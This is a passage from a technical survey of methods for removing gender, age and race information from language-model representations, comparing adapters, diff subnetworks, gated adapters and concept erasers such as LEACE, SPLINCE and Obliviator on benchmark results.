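$W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the vector from 768 numbers to 16, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to 768. Each adapter has 25,360 parameters, so one adapter in each of the twelve layers adds 304,320 parameters, less than 0.3% of the model. Because the adapters only add to $h$, removing them restores the original model exactly.

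An adapter, like an encoder trained against an adversary, can create features that deletion cannot. In the earlier example, A carries both signs of dementia and gendered wording, and B carries only the wording. Suppose A is 5 and B is 3. An adapter can pass the 3 through its narrow middle layer and subtract it from both numbers. The first becomes A − B, which is 2, and the second becomes 0 and no longer carries any information about gender.

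Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a related technique that adds its correction to a weight matrix instead of a vector:

$$W=W_0+BA^{T}$$

$W_0$ is the original weight matrix, which stays frozen, and $A$ and $B$ are matrices with only a few columns. If $W_0$ is 768 × 768 and $A$ and $B$ have four columns each, LoRA trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824.

### DAM: one adapter per attribute

Kumar and colleagues call their method DAM, for Debiasing with Adapter Modules. BERT stays frozen throughout, and training has three stages:

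1. Train a task adapter to predict the task label.
2. For each attribute, train a debiasing adapter against an adversary, using gradient reversal and no task loss.
3. Freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer that combines their outputs, using the task loss and the adversarial losses together.

The fusion layer combines the adapters' outputs by attention, using the vector that enters the adapters as the query. With one task adapter and adapters for gender and age, the result is

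$$z=a_{\text{task}}v_{\text{task}}+a_{\text{gender}}v_{\text{gender}}+a_{\text{age}}v_{\text{age}}$$

where each $v$ is an adapter's output and each $a$ is its weight.

Kumar and colleagues tested DAM on PAN16, the set of tweets that Hauzenberger and colleagues also used. The task is to predict mentions of other users, and the sensitive attributes are gender and age. In an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, a probe recovered gender with a balanced accuracy of 71.1% and age with 42.3%, where chance is 50% and 20%. With DAM, these fell to 51.6% and 22.0%, and task accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 92.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

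It's less clear which part of DAM is responsible for the debiasing. The fusion layer gave the task adapter a weight close to 1 for nearly every text and gave the debiasing adapters weights only slightly above 0. Stage 3 also trains the fusion layer against the adversaries, so much of the correction may come from that layer. Training a fusion layer with random adapters in place of the debiasing ones would help show how much the debiasing adapters contribute.

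Kumar and colleagues also argue that separate adapters prevent a model from losing its correction for one attribute while it learns to hide another. As evidence, they report that full fine-tuning against both adversaries left age leakage at 27.4%, compared with 21.9% when it targeted age alone. But the 27.4% figure has a standard deviation of 5.4 points over three runs, so the difference could easily be noise.

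DAM is also less modular than its motivation suggests. Kumar and colleagues trained separate versions for gender, for age and for both. The adapters can be shared across these versions, but each combination probably needs its own fusion layer, because a fusion layer trained with both debiasing adapters has not been trained with only one.

### ModDiffy: sparse changes to the weights

Hauzenberger and colleagues avoid the fusion layer by storing each correction as changes to the model's existing weights. Their method, ModDiffy, trains a diff subnetwork $\delta$ for each attribute. Adding $\delta$ to the original weights $\theta$ gives the corrected model, and subtracting it restores the original.

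Deleting a parameter is a special case of adding a correction to the weights, since setting a weight of 0.5 to zero is the same as adding −0.5 to it. ModDiffy can add any amount, and training finds amounts that hide the attribute while preserving performance on the task.

Each set of changes is the product of two sets of numbers:

$$\delta=m\odot w$$

The values in $w$ are the sizes of the changes, and those in $m$ determine which changes apply. If $w$ is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and $m$ is (1, 0, 0), only the first weight changes, by −0.2. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

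$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}}+\mathcal{L}_{0}$$

The task loss keeps the corrected model accurate. The debiasing loss uses either an adversary or maximum mean discrepancy, the direct comparison of two groups' representations. The last loss limits the number of non-zero changes. A plain count would give training no gradient to follow, because it moves only in whole steps. ModDiffy instead draws each entry of $m$ from a distribution that can produce exactly zero, and penalises the probability of any other value:

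$$\mathcal{L}_0=\sum_j\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_j-\log\left(-\frac{\gamma}{\zeta}\right)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\alpha_j$ is a trained number for weight $j$, and $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ are the distribution's lower and upper limits before its values are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Hauzenberger and colleagues set the limits to −1.5 and 1.5, which makes the second logarithm zero. A weight with $\log\alpha_j=2$ then adds 0.88 to the loss, and one with $\log\alpha_j=-2$ adds 0.12.

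After this stage, they keep at most the largest 1% of the changes (about 1.1 million numbers for BERT) and continue training those. In one version of the experiment on PAN16, removing gender information took changes to only 0.01% of the weights, or about 11,000, while removing age information used the full 1%. The result takes little storage, but training it takes considerable compute because the first stage has to consider changes throughout the network.

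Hauzenberger and colleagues train the subnetworks in two ways. In parallel training, each batch of texts first updates the model on the task and then updates each subnetwork in turn. In post-hoc training, they train the subnetworks after the model has learned the task, and keep the model and its classification head frozen. Only post-hoc training leaves an existing classifier unchanged, so only it fits the original argument for modules.

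All versions of the model share one classification head. This should keep their representations compatible, so that a user can add separately trained subnetworks together:

$$\theta+\delta_{\text{gender}}+\delta_{\text{age}}$$

PAN16 allows a direct test, because each tweet has labels for both attributes. These are the results with an adversarial loss, averaged over five runs:

| Correction | Task accuracy | Probe accuracy, gender (chance 50%) | Probe accuracy, age (chance 20%) |
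|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 70.4% | 53.6% |
| Gender module, post-hoc | 93.7% | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| Age module, post-hoc | 93.7% | 63.7% | 31.7% |
| Both post-hoc modules added | 92.3% | 57.7% | 32.0% |
| One post-hoc module trained on both | 93.6% | 52.6% | 30.9% |
| Both parallel modules added | 93.5% | 52.8% | 30.2% |

The two post-hoc modules hardly interfered with each other's debiasing. Together they removed 62% of the gender leakage above chance and 64% of the age leakage. The module trained on both attributes did better, especially for gender, where it removed 87%.

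Combining the post-hoc modules reduced accuracy. The model was wrong on 6.3% of tweets with either module alone but on 7.7% with both, about a fifth more errors. This is probably because training checks each module's accuracy only when it is used alone. Parallel training avoided the loss, perhaps because the classification head also learned from the corrected representations. A clinic with a finished classifier would therefore do best to train one module for each combination of attributes it expects to need, although this gives up some flexibility.

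The modules also overlap in what they remove. The gender module reduced age leakage from 53.6% to 45.4%, although its training did not target age. Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between gender and age in the data. A clinic that used the module to remove gender but wanted to keep age might therefore lose some age information too.

ModDiffy also reduced leakage in the tests on biographies and hate speech. In all of these experiments, though, the training and test data have the same distribution. They show that a module can hide an attribute with little loss in task performance when the link between attribute and label stays the same, but they don't test confounding shift.

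### ConGater: a correction with adjustable strength

Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, replace the on-off switch with a dial. Their method, ConGater, puts a small network after each transformer layer. The network computes a gate $g$, a list of values between 0 and 1, and multiplies each number in the layer's output by its own gate value:

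$$v=W_2\tanh(W_1h+b_1)+b_2,\qquad g=\text{t-sigmoid}_\omega(v),\qquad \text{output}=h\odot g$$

A gate can only shrink a number, but how much it shrinks the number depends on the whole vector. In the example with A = 5 and B = 3, a gate value of 0.4 for A would give 2, the same as A − B, if the network has learned to close this gate further when B is high.

The user sets the strength $\omega$ between 0 and 1, and it enters through the function

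$$\text{t-sigmoid}_\omega(x)=1-\frac{\log_2(\omega+1)}{1+e^x}$$

At x = 0, the denominator is 2. With ω = 0 the logarithm is 0 and the gate is fully open, at 1. With ω = 0.5 the logarithm is about 0.585, so the gate is at 1 − 0.585/2, or about 0.71. With ω = 1 the logarithm is 1 and the gate is at 0.5. Other inputs give a wider or narrower range:

| x | ω = 0 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
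| −3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Training uses only the two ends of the range. The task loss updates the model when ω = 0, while at ω = 1 the model stays frozen and the gates train on the task loss plus an adversarial loss. On PAN16, the leakage of each attribute fell steadily as Masoudian and colleagues raised ω, while task accuracy stayed about the same. At ω = 1, the probe recovered gender with 55.3% accuracy, down from 69.6% in ordinary fine-tuning, and age with 21.3%, down from 42.3%. Task accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 93.6% in ordinary fine-tuning.

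Gates for two attributes are harder to set than a gate for one. When Masoudian and colleagues multiplied the gates for gender and age, changing the strength for one attribute also changed the leakage of the other. They found that one of the best settings for hiding both was ω = 1 for age and only 0.1 for gender, so increasing both strengths may not give the best result.

The method also gave good results in a search experiment, where a penalty on gendered results replaced the adversary. Masoudian and colleagues measured search quality by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. They also scored the top ten results for gender neutrality:

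| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| ConGater, ω = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |
| Full fine-tuning, moderate penalty | 0.183 | 0.943 |
| Full fine-tuning, strong penalty | 0.079 | 0.972 |

ConGater kept better search quality than retraining the whole model at about the same neutrality. But the test used only queries for which a neutral answer is desirable. The main argument for being able to turn the correction off is that doing so could improve answers to questions such as those about pregnancy. Neither this test nor the classification experiments with DAM, ModDiffy and ConGater show whether it does.

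### Who sets the switch

Users can turn the correction off, which Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge is a danger in uses such as job recommendations, where fairness should not be optional. Adjustable strength is safer as a tool for auditors, who could run the same person's text at several strengths and see whether the decision changes. Masoudian and colleagues do this with the biography of a female physician whom their model mistook for a nurse with the correction off (ω = 0).

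With an automatic switch, users don't have to decide whether to apply the correction. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, attach a LoRA module to a language model and compare each input with 3,953 short descriptions of gender stereotypes. The module is active only if the input is similar enough to at least one of them. Training adds a stereotype to the prompt and penalises the module if this changes the model's predictions, so it doesn't need an adversary.

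The improvement was modest. For Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the stereotype score fell from 67.5 to 64.4 on StereoSet and from 59.1 to 55.6 on a similar benchmark. For Qwen3-4B, it fell by about one point on StereoSet and half a point on the other benchmark. This kind of switch would not suit a dementia classifier, because the wording of a kitchen scene description can reveal the speaker's gender even though the description resembles no stereotype.

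Training can also set how strongly each attribute is removed. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) does this for recommendation systems with a gate that computes the strength from each representation. LoRA modules then restore task information lost in the removal. This repair improves accuracy, so it could also bring back the attribute where it helps predict the label. The probe should test the representation after the repair.

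### The module and the training loss are separate choices

Most of the results above come from modules trained against an adversary, so comparing "adapters" with "adversarial training" can be misleading. Both may use the same loss and differ only in where they store the correction.

Hauzenberger and colleagues varied the two choices separately on PAN16. The table gives probe accuracy after each method tried to remove gender and age together:

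| Where the correction is stored | Adversary: gender | Adversary: age | Mean discrepancy: gender | Mean discrepancy: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the model's weights | 51.7% | 33.9% | 61.4% | 40.8% |
| Adapter | 51.6% | 27.5% | 64.2% | 34.9% |
| Diff subnetwork, post-hoc | 52.6% | 30.9% | 66.9% | 47.4% |
| Diff subnetwork, parallel | 52.3% | 28.3% | 52.7% | 29.4% |

With an adversary, where the correction was stored changed gender leakage by at most one point. Replacing the adversary with maximum mean discrepancy raised gender leakage by 10 to 14 points in three of the four designs. In the fourth, parallel training, leakage was low under either loss, so how a module is trained can matter too. Age leakage varied more between designs, even with an adversary.

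Modules trained against an adversary also have the usual weaknesses of adversarial training: training can be unstable, and a new probe can still recover the sensitive attribute. ConGater lets a user weaken the correction after training, but strengthening it beyond the trained maximum requires retraining.

A lower leakage figure in one paper than in another is weak evidence of a better method, even though the same research group in Linz developed DAM, ModDiffy and ConGater. Probes predicted age from an ordinary fine-tuned BERT with 53.6% accuracy in the ModDiffy experiments and about 42% in the DAM and ConGater experiments. The ModDiffy and DAM figures come from the best of five probes, while the ConGater figures are averages over five.

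### Modules trained on swapped words

Some modules learn from edited text instead of an adversary. Counterfactual data augmentation takes a sentence such as "He is a doctor" and adds "She is a doctor" to the training data, so that the occupation appears equally often with each gender. ADELE (2021), as described in *FairLangProc* (2025), trains adapters on such text. A second adapter, for the task, then sits on top of the debiasing adapter and depends on it. Kumar and colleagues criticise this design because users can't freely remove the debiasing adapter.

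Xie and Lukasiewicz found that adapters trained on text with gendered words swapped reduced BERT's preference for gender-stereotyped sentences from 57.3% to 51.7% on one benchmark and from 60.3% to 56.0% on another. The adapters did better than training all of BERT's weights on the same text. The approach worked less well for race and religion, possibly because lists of words to swap capture those attributes poorly.

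Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) apply the idea to fine-tuned classifiers in *PEFTDebias*. They first train a small module on swapped text, then insert it into BERT, freeze it and fine-tune the rest of the model on the task. This reverses the order used in post-hoc ModDiffy. Developers can reuse one module for several tasks, but the fine-tuned model has learned to work with the module in place, so removing it would not restore an ordinary classifier.

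The effect varied with the type of module. On biographies, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 13.05 points with ordinary fine-tuning. It fell to 11.98 with a soft prompt but rose slightly to 13.22 with an adapter and 13.67 with LoRA. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary fine-tuning. Agarwal and colleagues give no margins of error, and even the largest change, about one point out of 13, is small.

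They also measured how false positives in hate speech detection change when a text mentions a racial group. On the original data, this difference fell from 1.01 to 0.54 with a soft prompt and to 0.73 with LoRA. On sentences built from templates, it stayed at 0.01 with the soft prompt but rose to 0.12 with LoRA.

When Agarwal and colleagues reused the gender modules for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, only the soft prompt helped noticeably. The test sentences gave no information about gender, so "neutral" was always the right answer. The ordinary model answered "neutral" in 2% of cases, and the model with the soft prompt did so in 21%.

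Word swapping needs no gender labels, but it fits the dementia problem poorly. Replacing "he" with "she" in a description of a picture changes the gender of a person in the picture. The speaker's vocabulary and style stay the same, and a classifier can use these to guess the speaker's gender.

### Leaving the sensitive labels with an auditor

A developer may not be allowed to see sensitive attributes. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which a developer has data with task labels and an auditor has similar data with gender labels. Both start from the same frozen model and exchange LoRA modules, but they never share their data or classification heads. A clinic without gender records could work this way with a registry that has them. The Confounder Filter also has this advantage.

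Kamalaruban and colleagues tested three methods:

- **Sensitive unlearning.** The auditor trains a module to predict gender. The developer subtracts it from the model and then trains a task module.
- **Adversarial training.** The auditor trains a module with gradient reversal to hide gender, the developer trains a task module, and they alternate. The finished model uses both modules.
- **Orthogonality loss.** The auditor trains a module to predict gender. The developer trains a task module with a penalty meant to keep it from working in the same directions, and the finished model uses only the task module.

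They tested these on photographs of faces, using an image transformer with 86.6 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to text. The table gives the averages over three runs for two of the four tasks, with gaps between men and women:

| Task | Method | Accuracy | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldness | Ordinary LoRA | 0.983 | 0.433 | 0.038 |
| | Unlearning | 0.983 | 0.429 | 0.038 |
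| | Adversarial | 0.950 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| | Orthogonality | 0.986 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Age over 40 | Ordinary LoRA | 0.897 | 0.070 | 0.087 |
| | Unlearning | 0.891 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| | Adversarial | 0.872 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| | Orthogonality | 0.899 | 0.076 | 0.088 |

Unlearning had little effect. One likely reason is that the developer trains the task module after the subtraction, and nothing in that training stops the module from learning to use gender again.

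The evidence is too weak to support Kamalaruban and colleagues' conclusion that the orthogonality loss consistently reduces bias. The dramatic result for baldness depends on very few people. The ordinary model labelled women as bald at 0.4% of the rate for men. If half of the roughly 30,000 test images show women, it labelled about five of them as bald. Recognising one or two more bald women could greatly change the true positive gap.

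The formula for the penalty is also puzzling. As printed, for the matrices $A$ of the two modules, it is

$$\left\lVert A_{\text{task}}^{T}A_{\text{gender}}-I\right\rVert^2$$

with a matching term for $B$. If each matrix has one column, the product is a single number, which is 0 when the two columns are orthogonal. The penalty is then 1, and it falls to 0 when the product is 1, so the formula rewards a degree of overlap. Leaving out $I$ would give the intended effect. If the formula is not a misprint, something other than orthogonality produced the results.

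On age prediction, the orthogonality loss barely changed the true positive gap or the false positive gap. The adversarial method narrowed the true positive gap from 0.070 to 0.057 and the false positive gap from 0.087 to 0.064, but accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

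## Erasing the attribute from the representation

Concept erasure leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and transforms only the representation that enters the classification head, whereas adapters and diff subnetworks change the model's internal computation.

The head has no other input, so if this vector carries no information about gender, the prediction can't carry any either. A clinic can compute the representations of its transcripts once and fit an eraser to them without updating any of BERT's 110 million weights. It doesn't even need access to the weights, as long as it receives the vectors. Supporters also point to a proof that, after erasure, no linear probe (one that computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers) can do better than guessing. After adversarial training, a clinic can only try new probes, and one it hasn't tried might still recover gender.

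### Projecting the attribute away

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representation $x$. If its weight vector is $w$, they then remove the part of each representation that lies along $w$:

$$Px=x-\frac{w^Tx}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The weighted sum $w^TPx$ is zero for every speaker, so this classifier can no longer distinguish gender. Another classifier can usually still predict it from a different direction. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a new classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender. To correct a fine-tuned model, they insert the projection just before the head and retrain only the head.

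In GloVe vectors, which represent single words, 35 rounds of the projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still tell them apart with 85.0% accuracy.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared many rounds of projection with a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' average vectors. The single projection gave similar protection against linear classifiers and disturbed the other relations between words less.

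### Linear guardedness and LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) supplies the theory behind this result. A representation linearly guards gender if no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. The paper proves that this holds exactly when women and men have the same average representation.

Half of the proof takes one line. Let $s(x)$ be a linear probe's score and $\ell$ a convex error. For each gender $z$, the average error is at least as large as the error at the average representation:

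$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s(x),z)\mid z\big]\;\ge\;\ell\big(s(\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]),z\big)$$

If both genders have the same average, the right-hand side uses the same score for everyone, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. If the averages differ, a probe that gives the difference a small weight beats the constant guess. Equal averages also mean that every number in the representation has zero covariance with gender.

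Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance, among all those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as

$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(x-\mu)$$

- $\mu$ is the average representation over all speakers.
- $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each number in the representation and the covariance of each pair.
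- $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is the matrix that gives $\Sigma$ when multiplied by itself.
- $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma^{1/2}$, or its closest equivalent (the pseudoinverse) if no inverse exists. Multiplying by it "whitens" the data, so that all directions have equal variance.
- $P$ keeps only the direction in which the groups' averages differ after whitening.

LEACE therefore centres and whitens the vector, picks out the gender direction, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original.

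### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, with averages of 0, variances of 4 and 1, and no covariance. Half of the speakers are women, whose representations average (1, 0.5), and half are men, whose representations average (−1, −0.5). Here $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ halves the first number, $\Sigma^{1/2}$ doubles it, and both leave the second unchanged.

Whitening moves the women's average to (0.5, 0.5) and the men's to (−0.5, −0.5). The gender direction is the diagonal, so $P$ replaces both numbers with their mean. For a speaker at (3, 1), the calculation is:

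1. Whitening gives (1.5, 1).
2. The projection gives (1.25, 1.25).
3. Reversing the whitening gives (2.5, 1.25).
4. Subtracting this from (3, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.25).

For any speaker, the result is

$$r(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-2x_2)\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac14\right)$$

Both groups' averages are now (0, 0). LEACE moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 2.5. Removing the direction between the averages without whitening has the same effect on linear probes but moves the vectors by 3.4.

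Iterative nullspace projection does worse on these data. A least-squares gender classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), because the second number separates the groups better relative to its variance. Removing that direction leaves the women's average at (0.6, −0.3) and the men's at (−0.6, 0.3), so gender is still detectable. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which erases gender along with all other information in the representation.

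### Preserving the task with SPLINCE

LEACE makes the smallest change overall, but it does not account for which information the task needs. Suppose that people with dementia average (1, 0) in the same example and healthy people average (−1, 0). LEACE moves the dementia average to (0.5, −0.25), which shortens the distance between the two groups by almost half.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE, also keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) states both requirements compactly. If $g_c$ is the representation's covariance with the attribute, $g_y$ is its covariance with the task label, and the matrix $P$ now stands for the whole eraser, they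 are

$$Pg_c=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad Pg_y=g_y$$

LEACE only has to satisfy the first equation. In the example, SPLINCE gives $(x_1-2x_2)(1,0)$, which leaves the dementia average at (1, 0) and still moves both gender averages to zero.

Both erasers keep the same quantity, $x_1-2x_2$, and differ only in how they encode it. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in general, LEACE and SPLINCE lead to identical predictions if a clinic retrains a linear head after the erasure with no penalty on large weights. The choice between them matters if the head stays frozen or its training includes such a penalty.

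They tested the penalised case by fine-tuning BERT to recognise biographies of professors. Gender was correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. As they strengthened the correlation, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE in accuracy, both overall and for the worst-served group.

Erasure had a large but uneven effect when the head was frozen. Holstege and colleagues measured how an occupation's gender associations affect the odds that a language model continues with "he" instead of "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in an occupation's stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. A one-point rise in its factual score, which separates "waiter" from "waitress", multiplied the odds by 15.71 before erasure, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE thus increased the model's reliance on factual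 gender rather than just preserving it. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

### Equal averages, different spreads

A linear probe, like an adversary that is too simple, can miss differences that a nonlinear probe detects. Suppose the one number left after erasure is normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but has a standard deviation of 3 for women and 1 for men. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns a weight of zero and gives every speaker a 50% probability of being a woman. A probe that can measure distance from zero classifies a speaker as a woman if the value is below −1.57 or above 1.57. It correctly classifies 60% of the women and 88% of the men, for a balanced accuracy of 74%.

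Even the linear guarantee is limited, because its proof covers only convex loss functions, and the share of wrong answers is not convex. For example, a linear rule that answers "woman" only above 1.57 still has a balanced accuracy of 62%. Ordinary training would not find this rule, but someone could choose the cut-off by hand.

Protection against nonlinear probes matters most if a clinic shares its representations with others, puts a deeper classifier on top of them, or erases gender at a lower layer. In the last case, the remaining transformer layers are nonlinear and can pick up gender information that a linear probe would miss.

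### Erasers for nonlinear probes

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the groups' entire distributions. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that keeps $r$ dimensions of the representation and is trained to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. A smaller $r$ erases more of the attribute but also more of the other information. The method works better when LEACE first makes the groups' averages equal, since the discrepancy measure does not enforce this by itself.

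Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimise a kernel measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For $n$ speakers, its estimate is

$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH)$$

$K$ holds the similarity of every pair of representations, $L$ holds the similarity of every pair of attribute labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. For example, two women might have representations −2 and 2 and two men −1 and 1, with labels +1 for women and −1 for men. If similarity is the product of two values, HSIC is zero, because the groups have the same average representation. If the similarity of two representations is instead the product of their squares, HSIC is 2.25, because the women's squares are 4 and the men's are 1. Akbari and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which can detect any kind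 of dependence given enough data.

Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network to transform the representations so that their HSIC with gender falls. The loss also rewards dependence on the original representation and, if the user has task labels, on the task.
2. Find functions of the new representation that follow the task or the original representation closely but have no covariance with gender. Their values become the input to the next round.

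Akbari and colleagues also tested encoders that earlier methods had fine-tuned to hide an attribute. Adversarial Scrubbing (AdS) trains against an adversary, while FaRM uses a rate-distortion objective that spreads out the vectors within each group. With the best of the earlier methods in this comparison, race could still be predicted 12 points above chance from a model that predicts mentions in tweets and 13 points above chance from a sentiment model. Gender could be predicted 14 points above chance from a model that predicts professions from biographies. Obliviator brought all three close to chance.

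These figures are higher than in earlier studies partly because the probes were stronger. Akbari and colleagues trained ten nonlinear probes for each representation and reported the best. In one check, they trained a single deep encoder without Obliviator's second step. Their neural-network probes scored no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another type of classifier, recovered gender with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks had failed to train properly, so their results alone would have wrongly suggested that the encoder had removed the gender information.

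Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler design in October 2026. An encoder $e$ turns the representation $x$ into a new vector, and a decoder $d$ has to reconstruct $x$ from that vector and the attribute $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-d(e(x),c)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(e(x),c)$$

The decoder receives the speaker's gender separately, so the encoder can drop gender without harming the reconstruction but has to keep everything else. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the new vector is independent of gender, the vector retains all the other information in $x$. The proof assumes that this other information is independent of gender. A dementia dataset with α = 3 violates the assumption, because dementia is part of the other information and is three times as common among women. In simulations,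 small violations did little harm.

A clinic could also encode a woman's transcript, decode it with the label "man", and check whether the predicted probability of dementia changes.

The table compares the methods on the biographies, using an unmodified pretrained BERT. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time, and always guessing the most common of the 28 professions is right about 33% of the time.

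| Method | Gender probe | Profession accuracy | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, no task labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
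| Obliviator, with task labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The two sources used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little, but the autoencoder's 13-point lead over the better version of Obliviator is large. The autoencoder also used no profession labels, and it led on representations from three other language models. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, it kept profession accuracy at 76.3%, while the gender probe's accuracy was about 57%.

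Race was easier to remove from tweets without losing much accuracy on the main task. FaRM reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting race from 88.0% to 53.7%, where chance is 50%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD did worse on both measures, with 57.2% for race and 70.2% for sentiment, even though it kept only 15 dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's results to its linear projection, which is limited when a model encodes the attribute nonlinearly.

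Strong erasure also takes longer. On a fine-tuned BERT, Obliviator without task labels took 73 minutes to reduce the gender probe's accuracy to chance, and most of that time went to removing the last few points of accuracy. LEACE needs only averages, covariances and one matrix calculation.

### New speakers, other layers and missing labels

LEACE's guarantee applies to the data used to fit it. He et al. point out that it does not automatically extend to new data, and small datasets make this a serious problem. With two groups, LEACE in effect predicts each speaker's gender with a linear formula and subtracts a matching share of the difference between the groups' average representations. DementiaBank has 290 people and BERT's representation has 768 numbers, so a linear formula can generally fit the gender of all 290 exactly, partly by using features that match gender only by chance. It will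 predict the gender of new speakers less well, so the eraser will subtract too little. A clinic should therefore test the eraser on people whose data it did not use for fitting.

Erasing an attribute lowers task accuracy more when the attribute is correlated with the task label. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly race and sentiment were associated in samples of tweets, then erased race until a probe could predict it with only 55% accuracy. With no association, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Hiding race across such a sample also hides some of the sentiment. The attribute can still be detectable among people with the same label, as He and colleagues show for linear erasers.

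An eraser also works only at the layer where it is placed. If a clinic erases gender just before the head, anyone with access to an earlier layer can still read it there. If the clinic erases it earlier, the layers above may recover it from differences in spread between the genders. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which fits an eraser at each layer in turn, so that the earlier erasers have already removed the attribute from each layer's input. Even then, the guarantee at each layer covers only linear probes.

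Fitting any of these erasers requires attribute labels, though most don't need them afterwards. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, relaxed this requirement so that the labels don't have to be matched to individual texts. A clinic might know, for example, how many of its patients are women but not which transcripts are theirs. The algorithm alternates between assigning labels to texts and finding the directions that best fit that assignment. It can erase the wrong information when the attribute and the task label have similar proportions. If half the speakers are women and half have dementia, it may split the texts by dementia instead of gender and erase that. Shao, Ziser and Cohen recommend checking whether the assigned groups match the task labels before using the result.

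Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, do without attribute labels altogether. They predict whether users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, will find an answer helpful, and they use the profile text in which its author describes themselves. Their method, H-SAL, finds the directions in which the answers' representations vary most closely with the representations of the profiles, and removes the top 50. The version with labels, SAL, does the same with the attribute label in place of the profile. These are some of the gaps in true positive rates between groups, in percentage points, averaged over BERT and two larger models:

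| Attribute and site | No erasure | 50 random directions | SAL, with labels | H-SAL, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Reputation, Mathematics | 11.8 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |

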